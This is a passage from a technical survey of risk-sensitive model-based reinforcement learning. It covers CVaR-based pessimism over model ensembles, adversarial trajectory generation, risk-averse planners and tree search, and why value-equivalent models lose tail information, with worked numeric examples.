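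In the main experiments, N is 10, k is 2, and the belief gives every member of an ensemble the same probability.

This method averages over the randomness in each model and then ranks the models, whereas 1R2R ranks individual next states. Like CVaR over value estimates, it therefore ignores the chance of a bad outcome when the models agree on the probabilities. It also ignores disagreement about the next state unless that disagreement changes the value. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that subtract a penalty for disagreement, since models may predict different next states from which the robot would do equally well.

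Now suppose that nine tenths of the belief predicts a safe crossing and one tenth a certain fall:

| Value used | Effective probability of a fall | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the belief | 0.10 | 8.8 |
| Lowest of ten | 0.65 | −8.8 |
| Second lowest of ten | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| Third lowest of ten | 0.07 | 9.8 |

With k = 3, the agent is less cautious about the fall than if it had averaged, because the fall counts only if at least three of the ten draws predict it. With k = 2, averaging would also make the agent more cautious about any hazard predicted by models with less than about 2.5% of the belief's total probability. CVaR over the models never gives the worst model less weight than averaging does.

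Guo and colleagues used the same settings on all 18 robot datasets, and their method's average score was 88.2, compared with 85.2 for the best earlier method. They varied k on three robots, and k = 3 gave the highest score on two of them. On the third, Hopper, k = 3 lowered the real score from 107 to 91, with large differences between seeds. The score in the pessimistic game, which was meant to be a cautious estimate, was 107, or 16 points too high.

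Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an overly aggressive belief can still lead to risky behaviour. As with 1R2R, a hazard that every model in the ensemble rules out never appears, whatever k is.

### Training on the worst simulators

Training a policy on the worst members of an ensemble goes back to *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016). Its ensemble consists of physics simulators that differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. In each round, EPOpt draws 240 simulators, generates one rollout in each, and updates the policy on the worst 10% of rollouts. Training starts with all the rollouts, because using only the worst from the beginning made learning unstable. The stated objective is CVaR over the simulators' mean returns, but with one rollout per simulator, a rollout can also rank among the worst by chance.

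Hopper policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. A policy trained on masses around 6 worked across the whole tested range, from 3 to 9. In another test, the torso mass was fixed at 6 during training and only the other three properties varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as well as when the mass had varied in training. Training on known variations can therefore give some protection against variations left out of training.

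Someone still has to choose the range of simulators. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* that a wide range may produce a policy so cautious that it does worse everywhere, while a narrow one may leave out the real environment. Their agent narrows the range as it acts and applies CVaR to what remains. For example, a robot inserting a peg can learn the strength of its own movements within a few steps, but not the size of the peg, so it has to remain cautious about the size.

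EPOpt can also update its distribution over simulators from real trajectories. It found a good Hopper policy after 11 real episodes, even though the true mass and friction were far from the initial estimates. Rajeswaran and colleagues caution that the update becomes harder if the initial distribution gives the true values a very low probability.

### Steering a diffusion model towards bad trajectories

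*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) applies the idea to complete trajectories. Its method, AD-RRL, learns online. It repeatedly collects real trajectories, retrains a diffusion model on them, uses it to generate difficult trajectories, and trains the policy on these.

The diffusion model starts from random noise and a real starting state, and removes the noise from the whole trajectory over N steps. Each step draws a slightly cleaner trajectory from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. AD-RRL moves the mean of this distribution to

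μ − c · Σ · g,

where g is the direction in which changing the states would raise the predicted return most. A separate network predicts the return. The shift goes the opposite way, so each step makes the trajectory a little worse for the agent. The actions continue to follow the current policy.

The size of the shift depends on α:

c = √( 2 · ln(1/α) / (N · gᵀΣg) ).

This choice is meant to ensure that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before, which is the cap in CVaR's risk envelope. But the proof establishes the cap only at the shifted mean, and trajectories beyond that point can exceed it. For a single step with a return proportional to a normal variable, the shift at α = 0.1 lowers the average return by √(2 · ln 10), or 2.15, standard deviations. CVaR is only 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, and no permitted reweighting can lower the average further. The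 guided trajectories can therefore be worse on average than the CVaR tail they are supposed to represent.

Foffano and colleagues trained agents for 1.5 million real steps on five simulated tasks. The table gives average returns with the physics unchanged. AD-RRL adds adversarial guidance to PolyGRAD, a diffusion method. PPO is a standard model-free method, and CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to it.

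| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | CPPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 | 3,347 | 2,596 | 2,999 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,126 | 3,879 | 2,173 | 2,408 |
| Walker | 4,358 | 3,489 | 2,164 | 1,894 |
| Reacher | −4.0 | −4.5 | −6.1 | −5.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 |

The other baselines were TRPO, another standard method; DR-PPO, which trains on randomly varied physics; and M2TD3, which trains on the worst physics within a set range. M2TD3 scored only 362 on the unchanged Hopper, so beating it is weak evidence about worst-case training in general.

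The main test changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength after training. AD-RRL had the highest average return in most of these conditions, often well above PolyGRAD, so the adversarial guidance itself seems to help. But these results are averages and don't show whether the CVaR of the return improved. In some tasks, AD-RRL's returns also fell sharply under extreme changes, though they stayed above those of the other methods. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the guided trajectories are difficult but still plausible under the training physics, so they rarely include situations that arise only under very different physics.

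### Giving uncertain rollouts less weight

An agent can learn less from a model's predictions where the model is unreliable, instead of assuming the worst there. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ensemble of seven models. Each takes a random vector as an extra input, so it can predict distinct outcomes for the same action, such as an upright robot and a fallen one. In training, the model generates several candidate outcomes for each recorded transition, and only the closest one is moved towards the data. This avoids predicting a half-fallen robot, the average of the two outcomes, as a model that outputs a normal distribution would.

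WIMLE measures the standard deviation σ of the predictions across all models and random vectors. Each imagined transition then counts in the critic's training with weight

w = 1/(σ + 1),

while real transitions have a weight of 1. Because σ combines disagreement between models with randomness within each, a well-understood gamble can get as low a weight as an unfamiliar action.

The weight depends on the state and action but not on the outcome, so a fall and a safe crossing count equally if they follow the same action in the same state. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights of this kind leave the correct value estimate unchanged if the critic can fit every state and action separately. By the same argument, the weights don't remove the model's errors, but they make the critic learn more slowly from uncertain predictions, which gives an online agent time to collect real data.

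However, the weights change the balance between imagined and real data. Suppose half of the training transitions for an icy crossing are real and include no falls, and the other half are imagined and 20% of them are falls. Without weights, 10% of all the transitions are falls. If σ is 4, each imagined transition has a weight of 0.2, and the effective share of falls drops to 3.3%. If a real hazard is missing from the recorded data, the weighting makes the agent less cautious about it.

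Across 40 simulated control tasks, WIMLE generally matched or outperformed strong model-based and model-free methods. On a humanoid running task, it learned faster than an otherwise identical version with all weights set to 1. Early in training, that equal-weight version performed worse than a version without a model. These tests measured average performance and success, not tail risk.

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues discard whole rollouts instead. They add an ensemble of five small networks to DreamerV3 and measure uncertainty by the variance of the networks' predictions. The method flags an imagined step if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that depth in the rollout. It discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged.

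The threshold is relative, so the filter can miss an error that makes all rollouts equally uncertain. It can also remove real dangers, because a crash may lead to situations that the agent has rarely seen, and an early crash leaves more steps to flag than a late one. If the filter discards the one fall on the icy path, CVaR at 0.2 rises from −8 to 6.2, which is enough for an agent with a tail objective to choose the ice.

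In a driving simulator, the filtered agent travelled 502 metres with a crash intensity of 3,064, compared with 391 metres and 2,449 for DreamerV3. If crash intensity adds up over a drive, both agents had about 6 units per metre, so neither was clearly safer. Liu and colleagues also reward the agent for visiting uncertain states and don't report crashes for the filter alone, so the filter's own effect on safety is unknown.

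### Invented failures and missing ones

Suppose a robot's data contain 1,000 safe crossings of a frozen pond. The ice breaks once in 2,000 crossings on average, so 1,000 crossings would more likely than not include no break. There is also a new ramp, which is perfectly safe but absent from the data.

An adversary constrained only by the likelihood of the data can predict disaster on the ramp while still predicting that the pond is safe. Under a belief over models, the ramp looks worse only to the extent that the models disagree about its value, and the pond still looks safe if they all learned from the same 1,000 crossings. Hand-built simulators include breaking ice only if someone thought to vary its strength. A limit on the density ratio has the same gap as CVaR's own cap, because neither lets an adversary add a break that has zero probability under the model.

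The robot may then avoid the harmless ramp and cross the dangerous pond. Stronger pessimism can make the pond look even better by comparison if it lowers the ramp's predicted value further and leaves the pond's unchanged.

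## Looking ahead with distributions of returns

If the robot plans at the edge of the pond instead of following a policy trained in advance, it can apply CVaR directly to each plan it simulates. But it has to estimate the tail of each plan's return distribution within the time available for one decision, often a fraction of a second.

### Scoring sequences of actions

A common way to find a good sequence of actions is the cross-entropy method. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, describe how an earlier algorithm called PETS combines it with an ensemble of learned models:

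1. Draw a population of candidate sequences, each H actions long, from a normal distribution.
2. For each candidate, make several copies of the current state and roll each copy out with a model from the ensemble.
3. Score each candidate by its predicted returns.
4. Refit the normal distribution to the candidates with the best scores, and repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state and plan again.

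PETS scores a candidate by its mean return. A risk-averse planner needs to change only step 3, where it can score the candidate by CVaR or by the mean minus a multiple of the spread.

The tail also depends on whether the planner keeps one model for a whole rollout in step 2 or draws a new one at every step. Suppose one of five models predicts a fall on every icy square and the other four never do. On a path with five icy squares, 20% of rollouts end in a fall if the planner keeps one model per rollout, but 67% do if it draws a new one at every square. Keeping one model represents epistemic uncertainty better, because a model that is wrong about one icy square is probably wrong about the next.

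### A tail of one rollout

Suppose the robot compares one sequence of actions across the ice with one along the dry path, and generates 20 rollouts for each. Sorted from worst to best, the returns are:

- Ice: −20, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15
- Dry: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9

The middle column of the table shows the scores for the ice if the one rollout with a fall had happened to return 12 instead.

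| Score | Ice, one fall | Ice, no fall | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | −20 | 9 | 5 |

With 20 rollouts, CVaR at 0.05 is the lowest return. A single rollout moves it by 29 points but moves the mean by less than 2. Under all three cautious scores, the planner chooses the dry path if the sample contains the fall and the ice if it doesn't. If the model gives a fall a probability of 0.05, the planner would choose the ice in about 36% of its decisions, because its 20 rollouts would contain no fall. With 400 rollouts, CVaR averages the lowest 20 returns, and the planner would prefer the ice only if the sample contained at most two falls, when the expected number is 20.

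Searching over many candidates makes the problem worse. If ten candidates cross the ice in slightly different ways, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them has no falls in its 20 rollouts. The planner picks the highest score, so it will nearly always pick an icy sequence that was lucky. It can catch most of these errors by scoring the top candidates again with new rollouts.

The ranking can also fail for reasons other than sampling noise. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the action sequences that planners had evaluated using two released world models. These planners score a sequence by how close its predicted end state is to an image of the goal. In a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, although the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search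 and frequent replanning helped make up for the poor ranking. Replanning doesn't help a robot that has already broken, so high success rates in tasks like this maze are weak evidence that a planner can avoid irreversible accidents.

### Penalising disagreement

Radic Webster and Flach scored each sequence by its return minus β·ω, where ω measures how much the predicted states vary across rollouts. To compute ω, they divided the variance at each step by its usual size at that depth, because predictions always spread out more at later steps, and averaged the results over the sequence. With β = 0, the method is the same as PETS.

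They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They removed from the training data every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, trained the models on the rest and froze them. Over three seeds, the penalised planner spent less time in the missing region than PETS and earned less reward. The task did not penalise leaning that way, so the test measured how well the planner avoids states missing from the training data, not how well it avoids low returns.

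The sign of such a term determines whether the agent avoids or seeks uncertainty. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (Miłoś, Kuciński et al., 2019) raised the score of actions on which an ensemble of value functions disagreed, which helped the agent explore puzzles with few rewards.

### Risk-averse path-integral control

Path-integral control is a related planning method for vehicles and robots. It adds random noise to its current plan to get thousands of candidates, simulates each one, and uses their weighted average as the new plan. A candidate with cost S has a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), so low-cost candidates dominate the average.

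Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made this planner risk-averse. For each of 1,024 candidates, their controller simulates 300 further runs with random disturbances and computes the CVaR of a cost for collisions and for leaving the track. If the CVaR exceeds a set limit, the controller adds ten times the CVaR to the candidate's cost. With their λ of 0.35 and a limit of 0.6, one of the settings they tested, going just over the limit divides a candidate's weight by about 28 million. This effectively discards the candidate unless nearly all the others are over the limit too.

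In simulation, the controller had 80% fewer collisions than the ordinary version at about the same lap time, with both using the same total number of simulated runs. On a physical 1/28-scale car, collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap, and average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. A graphics processor could simulate all 307,200 runs 44 times a second. An overly strict limit on the worst 10% of runs made overall performance worse, and Yin and colleagues advise relaxing it.

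These results depend on a vehicle model supplied by the researchers and on disturbances of a known form. *Pay Attention to How You Drive* (2023) uses the same kind of controller with a learned model for off-road driving. The controller simulates each candidate several times and averages the costs of the worst runs. Other versions differ in what they treat as uncertain. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), each simulated run uses different values for unknown physical properties, drawn from the controller's current belief about them. The controller computes one CVaR for the cost and another for the safety margin. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) applies CVaR to the uncertain predictions of where obstacles will be, but treats the robot's own position in each simulated run as fixed. Sampling both together would take more computation.

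### Plans that can't react

All these planners evaluate a fixed sequence of actions, although the agent will see what happens along the way. Suppose one of two passages is blocked, with equal probability, and the robot can see which one when it reaches the junction. Taking the open passage returns 12 and taking the blocked one returns −20. A plan that commits to either passage in advance has a mean of −4 and a CVaR at 0.25 of −20, so the planner keeps the robot at its base, for a return of 0. A plan in which the robot looks first and then takes the open passage returns 12 every time. Replanning at the junction would find the open passage, but the robot doesn't reach the junction because the planner keeps it at its base.

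*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) introduces a planner called CoLaP, whose plans can branch in this way. It samples eight futures and weights them equally. One baseline scores a fixed sequence by the average of its two worst futures, which is CVaR at 0.25. This tests whether risk aversion can replace branching. In the example of the two passages, risk aversion can't replace it, because it only strengthens the preference for staying at home.

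### RiskZero

Tree search is an older way to plan for reactions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new state at the end, estimates its value and uses that estimate to update the values of the actions it followed. AlphaZero searched with the known rules of chess and Go. Its successor MuZero instead learns a model, which must predict rewards, values and good actions but needn't reproduce what the agent sees.

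Yassin and Wen presented *RiskZero*, the first risk-sensitive method in the MuZero family, at the ICML conference in 2026. It aims for static risk, so it divides the return of a whole run into the return so far, the rewards within the search and the return after the search ends. A separate head of the network predicts a distribution for each part. One simulation works as follows:

1. The network compresses the observations so far into a latent state, the root of the tree. It also predicts the return so far, and the search draws D samples from this distribution.
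2. The search moves down the tree. For every action, the model predicts one next latent state and a distribution of rewards, from which the search draws D samples.
3. At a new state, the search draws D samples from the predicted distribution of later returns.
4. It adds up the first sample of each part, then the second, and so on, with later rewards discounted. This gives D possible totals for the whole run.
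5. It sorts the totals and takes a weighted average, which for CVaR is the mean of the lowest αD totals. Other coherent measures use different weights.
6. It passes this number back up the tree and updates the estimate for each action on the path.

RiskZero's head for the return so far makes its prediction from past observations and actions, not from the rewards the agent actually received, so the calculation includes the risk from earlier steps. Adding up the actual rewards would only add the same known number to every option, which wouldn't change their order. Suppose the robot had a 0.1 probability of losing 20 points at an earlier step. It now chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. For future rewards alone, CVaR at 0.1 is 5 for the safe option and −5 for the gamble. Over the whole run, it is −15 for the safe option and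 −11.5 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. Including the earlier risk prevents the kind of reversal that Gagne and Dayan's tree showed. The drawback is that the agent doesn't adjust to good or bad luck in its rewards, although the best policy for static CVaR sometimes has to.

RiskZero chooses among actions at the root with Gumbel search, a method that *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) also uses and explains. The search adds random noise to the scores that the network gives to the actions and keeps the n actions with the highest scores. It then divides its simulations into rounds and, after each round, drops the weaker half of the actions, which in RiskZero means those with worse risk estimates. With eight actions and 48 simulations, each action gets two simulations in the first round, the best four get four each in the second, and the last two get eight each in the third. Gumbel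 search needed less data to learn and fewer samples per simulation than an ordinary tree search.

Yassin and Wen prove that the estimated values converge to those of the best stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every time step. The proof requires every history to have a positive probability and the policy to be a softmax, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its score after a positive linear rescaling. In a long task an agent sees only a tiny fraction of all possible histories, so the theorem holds in the limit and does not describe a trained network. A second result justifies averaging risk estimates in the tree. For a coherent risk measure, a deterministic policy has the best average risk estimate exactly when it has the best true risk for the whole return.

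The tests included environments for risk-sensitive learning from pixels and larger combinatorial tasks. RiskZero outperformed existing risk-sensitive methods in every test and learned from less data.

### What deterministic dynamics leave out

Yassin and Wen list three restrictions: stationary policies, a fixed set of discrete actions, and deterministic dynamics. The last matters most for hazards, because the model predicts a single next latent state for each action. The tree therefore has one node for "after crossing the ice", whether the robot fell or not, and any risk has to appear in the predicted distributions of rewards and later returns.

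This works if chance affects only the rewards. It can fail if chance affects what happens next, because separate draws break the link between an accident and its consequences. Suppose a fall has a probability of 0.1, costs 10 points at once and ends the run, while a safe crossing costs nothing and leads to a later return of 12. The true total is −10 or 12, and CVaR at 0.1 is −10. RiskZero's reward head can correctly learn a 10% chance of −10, and its value head a 10% chance of 0. But if the search draws from them independently, most of the falls get a later return of 12:

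| Reward | Later return | Total | Probability if drawn separately | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| −10 | 12 | 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The mean is 9.8 in both cases, but CVaR at 0.1 rises from −10 to −1. The planner underestimates the risk even though every head is accurate. With a single node, the search also cannot plan different reactions to a fall and a safe crossing.

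For models of the kind MuZero learns, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) finds that deterministic models can be enough to predict accurate values, but that calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's learned model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. A risk-averse search may favour such unseen policies if the policy that gathered the data took more risks.

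Yassin and Wen suggest combining their method with Stochastic MuZero, whose tree has separate branches for chance events, and adding information about past rewards to the state.

### Tree search with an exact simulator

Two other recent tree-search methods branch on random outcomes, but neither learns its model. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) optimises nested CVaR. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) maximises the mean reward while limiting the CVaR of a separate cost.

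| Method | Source of next states | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| RiskZero | Learned latent model | Static risk of the return |
| CATSO and PATSO (Trinh and colleagues) | Exact simulator | Nested CVaR of the return |
| CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS (Zhang and colleagues) | Exact simulator | Mean reward, with a limit on the CVaR of the cost |

In CATSO and PATSO, each action in the tree stores a distribution. Every simulation adds one sample, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state the simulator drew. To choose an action, the search randomly varies the weights of the stored samples, computes CVaR and adds a bonus for actions it has tried less often. The weights vary more when there are few samples, which also encourages exploration. The value of a state is the average CVaR of its actions, weighted by how often the search tried each.

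The two algorithms differ only in how they store the distribution. CATSO rounds each sample to the nearest point on a grid. PATSO keeps the samples themselves and merges the two closest when it runs out of space. A single disastrous return is usually far from the other samples, so merging tends to leave it intact.

With n simulations, the expected error in the root's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. The proof assumes a tree of limited depth, bounded rewards, a finite number of possible next states and a single best action at each node. Rounding or merging adds an error that is divided by the CVaR level α, so a small α magnifies it.

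Trinh and colleagues compared the algorithms with ordinary tree searches that store only average values. The table includes UCT, the standard search of this type. Trinh and colleagues planned for nested risk but measured static CVaR, as Rigter and colleagues did with 1R2R.

| Task and CVaR level | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, 0.25 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Road network, 0.05 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
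| Path beside a cliff, 0.05 | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Betting, 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |

The treasure task shows how much average return can be lost by optimizing for the tail. The safe option gives a reward of 2. The risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for an average of 194. Its CVaR at 0.25 reflects only the loss, so both new algorithms choose the safe option. On the road network, CATSO hardly improved on UCT, even though its estimate of the root's value was the most accurate. Each move along a lane there gives −4, and PATSO's score is close to the −28 of a route with seven such moves. Neither algorithm found the safest plan in the betting game, which is never to bet and has a CVaR of 0 because nothing can be lost.

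None of the other searches in the comparison took risk into account, and Trinh and colleagues tuned the CVaR level separately for each task. So the results show that storing distributions helps a search avoid very low returns, but not that these algorithms are better than other risk-averse ones. Trinh and colleagues leave learned models to future work and expect model errors to interact with the stored distributions.

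Tree search can also use risk measures other than CVaR. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic risk measure, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. For ordinary sums of costs, the best policy under this measure depends only on the current state and the time step, so the agent doesn't have to track a budget. Here too, the environment's transition probabilities are given.

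### What the guarantees cover

CVaR-MCTS, the basic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, gives each action the score

mean reward + exploration bonus − λ · (estimated CVaR of the cost + margin − remaining budget).

The margin is larger for actions that the search has tried less often. The multiplier λ rises whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget, and falls otherwise. A theorem of the PAC type ("probably approximately correct") states how many visits make the estimate reliable. With a single limit, the true CVaR exceeds it by at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the estimate meets the limit and the search has visited each internal node at least

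4 · ln(2/δ) / (α² · ε²)

times. For α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 148,000 visits to every internal node. At α = 0.05 it is four times as many.

In a simulated highway, CVaR-MCTS had an average reward of 0.76 and a cost CVaR (at level 0.1) of 0.30, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for ordinary tree search. W-MCTS, the more cautious version, reached 0.84 and 0.24. But the reward and the average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every method and road type, so the tests contain hardly any conflict between performance and safety. The tests are also weak evidence of whether the methods keep to the cost limit, which was 4 for a drive of 20 steps. Every method was far below the limit if the reported costs are totals, but above the equivalent of 0.2 per step if they are averages per step.

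W-MCTS is meant to allow for errors in a learned model. It takes the worst CVaR over all distributions within a certain distance of the estimated one. This adds a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the search has visited the state. The penalty is the same for all actions in that state, so it can affect the choice between them only by changing λ.

The shrinking penalty is also a problem if the model is learned. N counts simulated visits, so a long search reduces the penalty to almost nothing, even if the model wrongly rules out a fall.

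## What the model must be trained to preserve

A planner can only weigh outcomes that its model represents. A network of limited size can't represent everything about its environment, so its training loss determines where it makes errors. Some losses that suit an agent maximising mean return remove the information needed to compute CVaR.

### Likelihood and value

Maximum likelihood rewards accuracy in every part of a prediction, whether or not it affects the return. Suppose the robot's true probability of sliding into the canal is 0.001, but the model predicts 0.0001. This error raises the average loss by about 0.0014 (using natural logarithms). If the model also predicts the brightness of one pixel with a normal distribution, and makes the standard deviation 10% too large, the loss rises by about 0.0085, six times as much. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so a network with limited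 capacity lowers the loss more by improving its predictions of how the snow looks than by correcting the probability of an accident.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measures how much a planner's success depends on which parts of the state the model predicts wrongly. In its grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them are irrelevant to the task. The paper compares two models with almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded in 97% of episodes when the errors affected only the irrelevant numbers, but in only 37% when they also affected the relevant ones.

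Value-aware training tries to put the errors where they do no harm. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the idea from a 2017 loss by Farahmand and colleagues to MuZero. For each recorded state and action, the 2017 loss compares the expected value of the next state under the learned model T̂ and the true transition function T:

loss = max over V of | Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) |,

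where V ranges over a chosen set of value functions. A model can ignore the snow at no cost if no function in the set depends on it. The ideal result is a value-equivalent model, which gives every policy the correct expected return. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved that the best policy in such a model is also the best in the real environment, provided that the agent maximises the mean.

### When only the mean survives

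Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the same holds for a risk-sensitive agent. Their counterexample has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Action a always gives a reward of 0. Action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so always choosing b produces a discounted return uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give 0 is value-equivalent, because every policy has a mean return of 0 both in reality and in the model.

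The tails differ, however. For a uniform distribution on [−2, 2], CVaR at level α is 2α − 2, so always choosing b has a CVaR of −1.8 at α = 0.1. The model predicts a CVaR of 0, the same as for a, so the agent has no reason to avoid b.

A value-equivalent model can also make the agent strictly prefer the wrong option. For the robot at the fork, a model in which the icy path always returns 8 and the dry path always returns 7 gets both means right. An agent that maximises CVaR in this model takes the icy path at every α. At α = 0.2, that path's true CVaR is −8, while the dry path's is 5.5. The training data may well have included the fall, but the loss only required the model to capture the fall's effect on the average return.

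Kastner and colleagues prove that value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for risk measures that are increasing functions of the mean. The proof generalises the example. If a measure scores two reward distributions differently although they have the same mean, one can build an environment with one action for each. A model that replaces both distributions with their mean is value-equivalent, but it predicts the same reward for both actions, so a planner using it can't distinguish them. Not every value-equivalent model misleads a cautious planner, since a perfect maximum-likelihood model is also value-equivalent.

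They also give a lower bound, for spectral risk measures, on how much an agent can lose. Here φ(u) is the weight of the quantile at level u. They call a measure (ε, δ)-strictly risk-sensitive if it gives weight less than δ to the top ε of quantiles. The formula printed beside this description, φ(ε) ≤ δ, limits the weight of the top 1 − ε instead. The proof uses φ(1 − ε) ≤ δ, which matches the description, so the printed formula appears to be a mistake.

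CVaR at level α gives no weight at all to the top 1 − α of quantiles, so ε = 1 − α and δ = 0. The bound then states that for some environment and some value-equivalent model of it, planning with the model loses at least

(1 − α) · R_max / (1 − γ)

in every state, where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the example, this is 0.9 · 1/0.5 = 1.8, exactly the loss calculated above. It falls to 1 at α = 0.5 and to 0 at α = 1, so the possible damage grows with risk aversion. The paper's general version, for δ above 0, isn't reliable. Applied to the mean, it gives a positive loss where there is none.

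### Matching the distribution, or parts of it

The first remedy is to require a distribution-equivalent model, which gives every policy the correct distribution of returns. The best policy in such a model is also the best in reality for any risk measure. The model doesn't have to reproduce the whole environment. For example, it can treat falling to the left and falling to the right as one event if they have the same consequences. The theorem behind this result covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, but the best policy for static CVaR may also need to track a running budget.

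Distribution equivalence is an impractical training target because a return distribution can have infinitely many degrees of freedom and a critic stores only a finite summary of it.

The second remedy is to choose a few statistics of the return and train the model to get those right for every policy. Kastner and colleagues call this statistical functional equivalence, which reduces to value equivalence if the only statistic is the mean. If the statistics are the mean and the mean square, the model is good enough for an agent that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In general, the model supports optimal planning for any risk measure that can be calculated from the chosen statistics.

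Some statistics can't be updated exactly, which makes the choice harder. If one next state has a mean return of 12 and the other a mean of −20, the mean of the mixture follows from the two means and their probabilities, but the median of the mixture doesn't follow from the two medians. The same is true of CVaR and of any finite set of quantiles, so the algorithm has to construct a plausible distribution from the stored statistics before each update. Moments (the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on) allow exact updates. Rowland and colleagues proved in 2019 that, among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, moments are essentially the only ones that do.

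For a small environment, one evaluation of the training loss works as follows:

1. Take a set of policies and calculate the true return statistics of each one in every state.
2. Apply the learned model's own update to these statistics k times.
3. Add up the squared differences between the results and the true statistics.

If the model is right for these policies, the update leaves the statistics unchanged and the loss is zero. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Kastner and colleagues trained on 1,000 random ones. They acknowledge that their theorems assume all policies, and they leave open what effect using a random sample has.

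### Tests on grids and stock options

The first experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses four rooms and has a 20% chance of slipping at each step. Some squares give a small reward if it moves as intended and a large penalty if it slips. Their average reward is slightly positive, so a risk-neutral agent walks through them, but a cautious one should avoid them. In the second, the agent walks along a windy cliff. In the third, it crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time.

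For each task, the team trained 20 models of each type and used each model to plan for CVaR at 0.5. They evaluated the resulting policies over 1,000 real trajectories per model. Models trained to match the first two moments gave better CVaR than value-equivalent ones in all three tasks.

In the second experiment, agents learned when to exercise a stock option. Kastner and colleagues started from Lim and Malik's model-free method and added either a value-equivalent model or one trained to match the critic's statistics. They trained the agents on simulated prices and tested them on real stock prices of ten large US companies from 2016 to 2019. After 10,000 interactions, the agent with the statistics-matching model had clearly better CVaR, averaged over ten seeds, than the model-free agent at all levels below about 0.8. The agent with the value-equivalent model had just as much simulated experience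 but did poorly at low levels, as the theory predicts.

Kastner and colleagues tested the argument about wasted capacity by adding state dimensions that had nothing to do with the option. The model with matched statistics outperformed the maximum-likelihood model by more with six such dimensions than with two. Maximum likelihood is therefore a poor choice mainly when the environment has a lot of irrelevant detail. They accept that it may work well for a risk-sensitive planner if the model is expressive enough and the data are plentiful.

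### Two moments don't determine CVaR

The grid-world models matched the mean and the mean square, but the planner then maximised CVaR, which these two numbers don't determine. The following distributions share both:

| Return | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 (10%) or 1/3 (90%) | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | −3 |

The second option is better at level 0.5 and much worse at 0.1. A model that matches only two moments could swap one for the other without increasing its loss.

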